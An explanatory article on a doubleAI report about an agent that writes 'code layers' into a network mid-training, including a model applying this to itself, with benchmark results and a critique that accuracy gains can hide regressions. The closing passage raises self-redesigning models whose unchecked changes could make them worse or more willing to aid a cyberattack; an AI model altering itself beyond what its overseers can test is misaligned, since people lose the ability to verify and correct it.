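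doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (November 2026) describes an AI agent that works inside a neural network's training run and is meant to change the network's behaviour. Training normally adjusts only the network's parameters, while people choose the data, the objective (the measure training tries to improve), the update rule that turns errors into adjustments, and the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers). The agent can change all of these while the network is still learning.

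Maxwell's agent reads the network's internal state and looks for what doubleAI calls "unmet demand", something the network needs to calculate but fails to learn. The agent writes several small programs that might help, ranks them against that demand, and adds the best one to the network as a "code layer". Ordinary training then continues and adjusts how much the network relies on the new layer. In an experiment with nanochat, a small language model, the agent devised its own measure of unmet demand, which doubleAI calls the "phantom gradient". One of the layers it wrote lets the network correct itself using its recent errors.

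The largest gain came on CLRS-Text, a set of problems based on classical algorithms. A network with ordinary training could solve problems of the sizes in its training data but often failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised its accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent on itself. Its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71% with a code layer that reads the model's internal state.

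doubleAI ranks the candidates by unmet demand and then measures accuracy on test problems. An equivalence proof would not help here, because a network that behaved exactly as before would not have improved. The in-between sizes are a good test of whether the network has learned a general method, particularly if the agent never saw examples of those sizes while writing the network's layers.

Accuracy is a much weaker guarantee than equivalence, however, because an average can hide losses. If the two competitions had 60 problems in total, a rise from 64% to 71% would mean about four more correct answers. The model could make that gain by solving eight new problems and failing four it used to solve. A mathematics test also wouldn't show whether the new layer had made the model worse at translation or more likely to help with a cyberattack. doubleAI expects future models to redesign themselves,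 with people setting only the goal and the rules. The tests would then have to cover everything people want a model to keep doing, as well as what they want it to do better.
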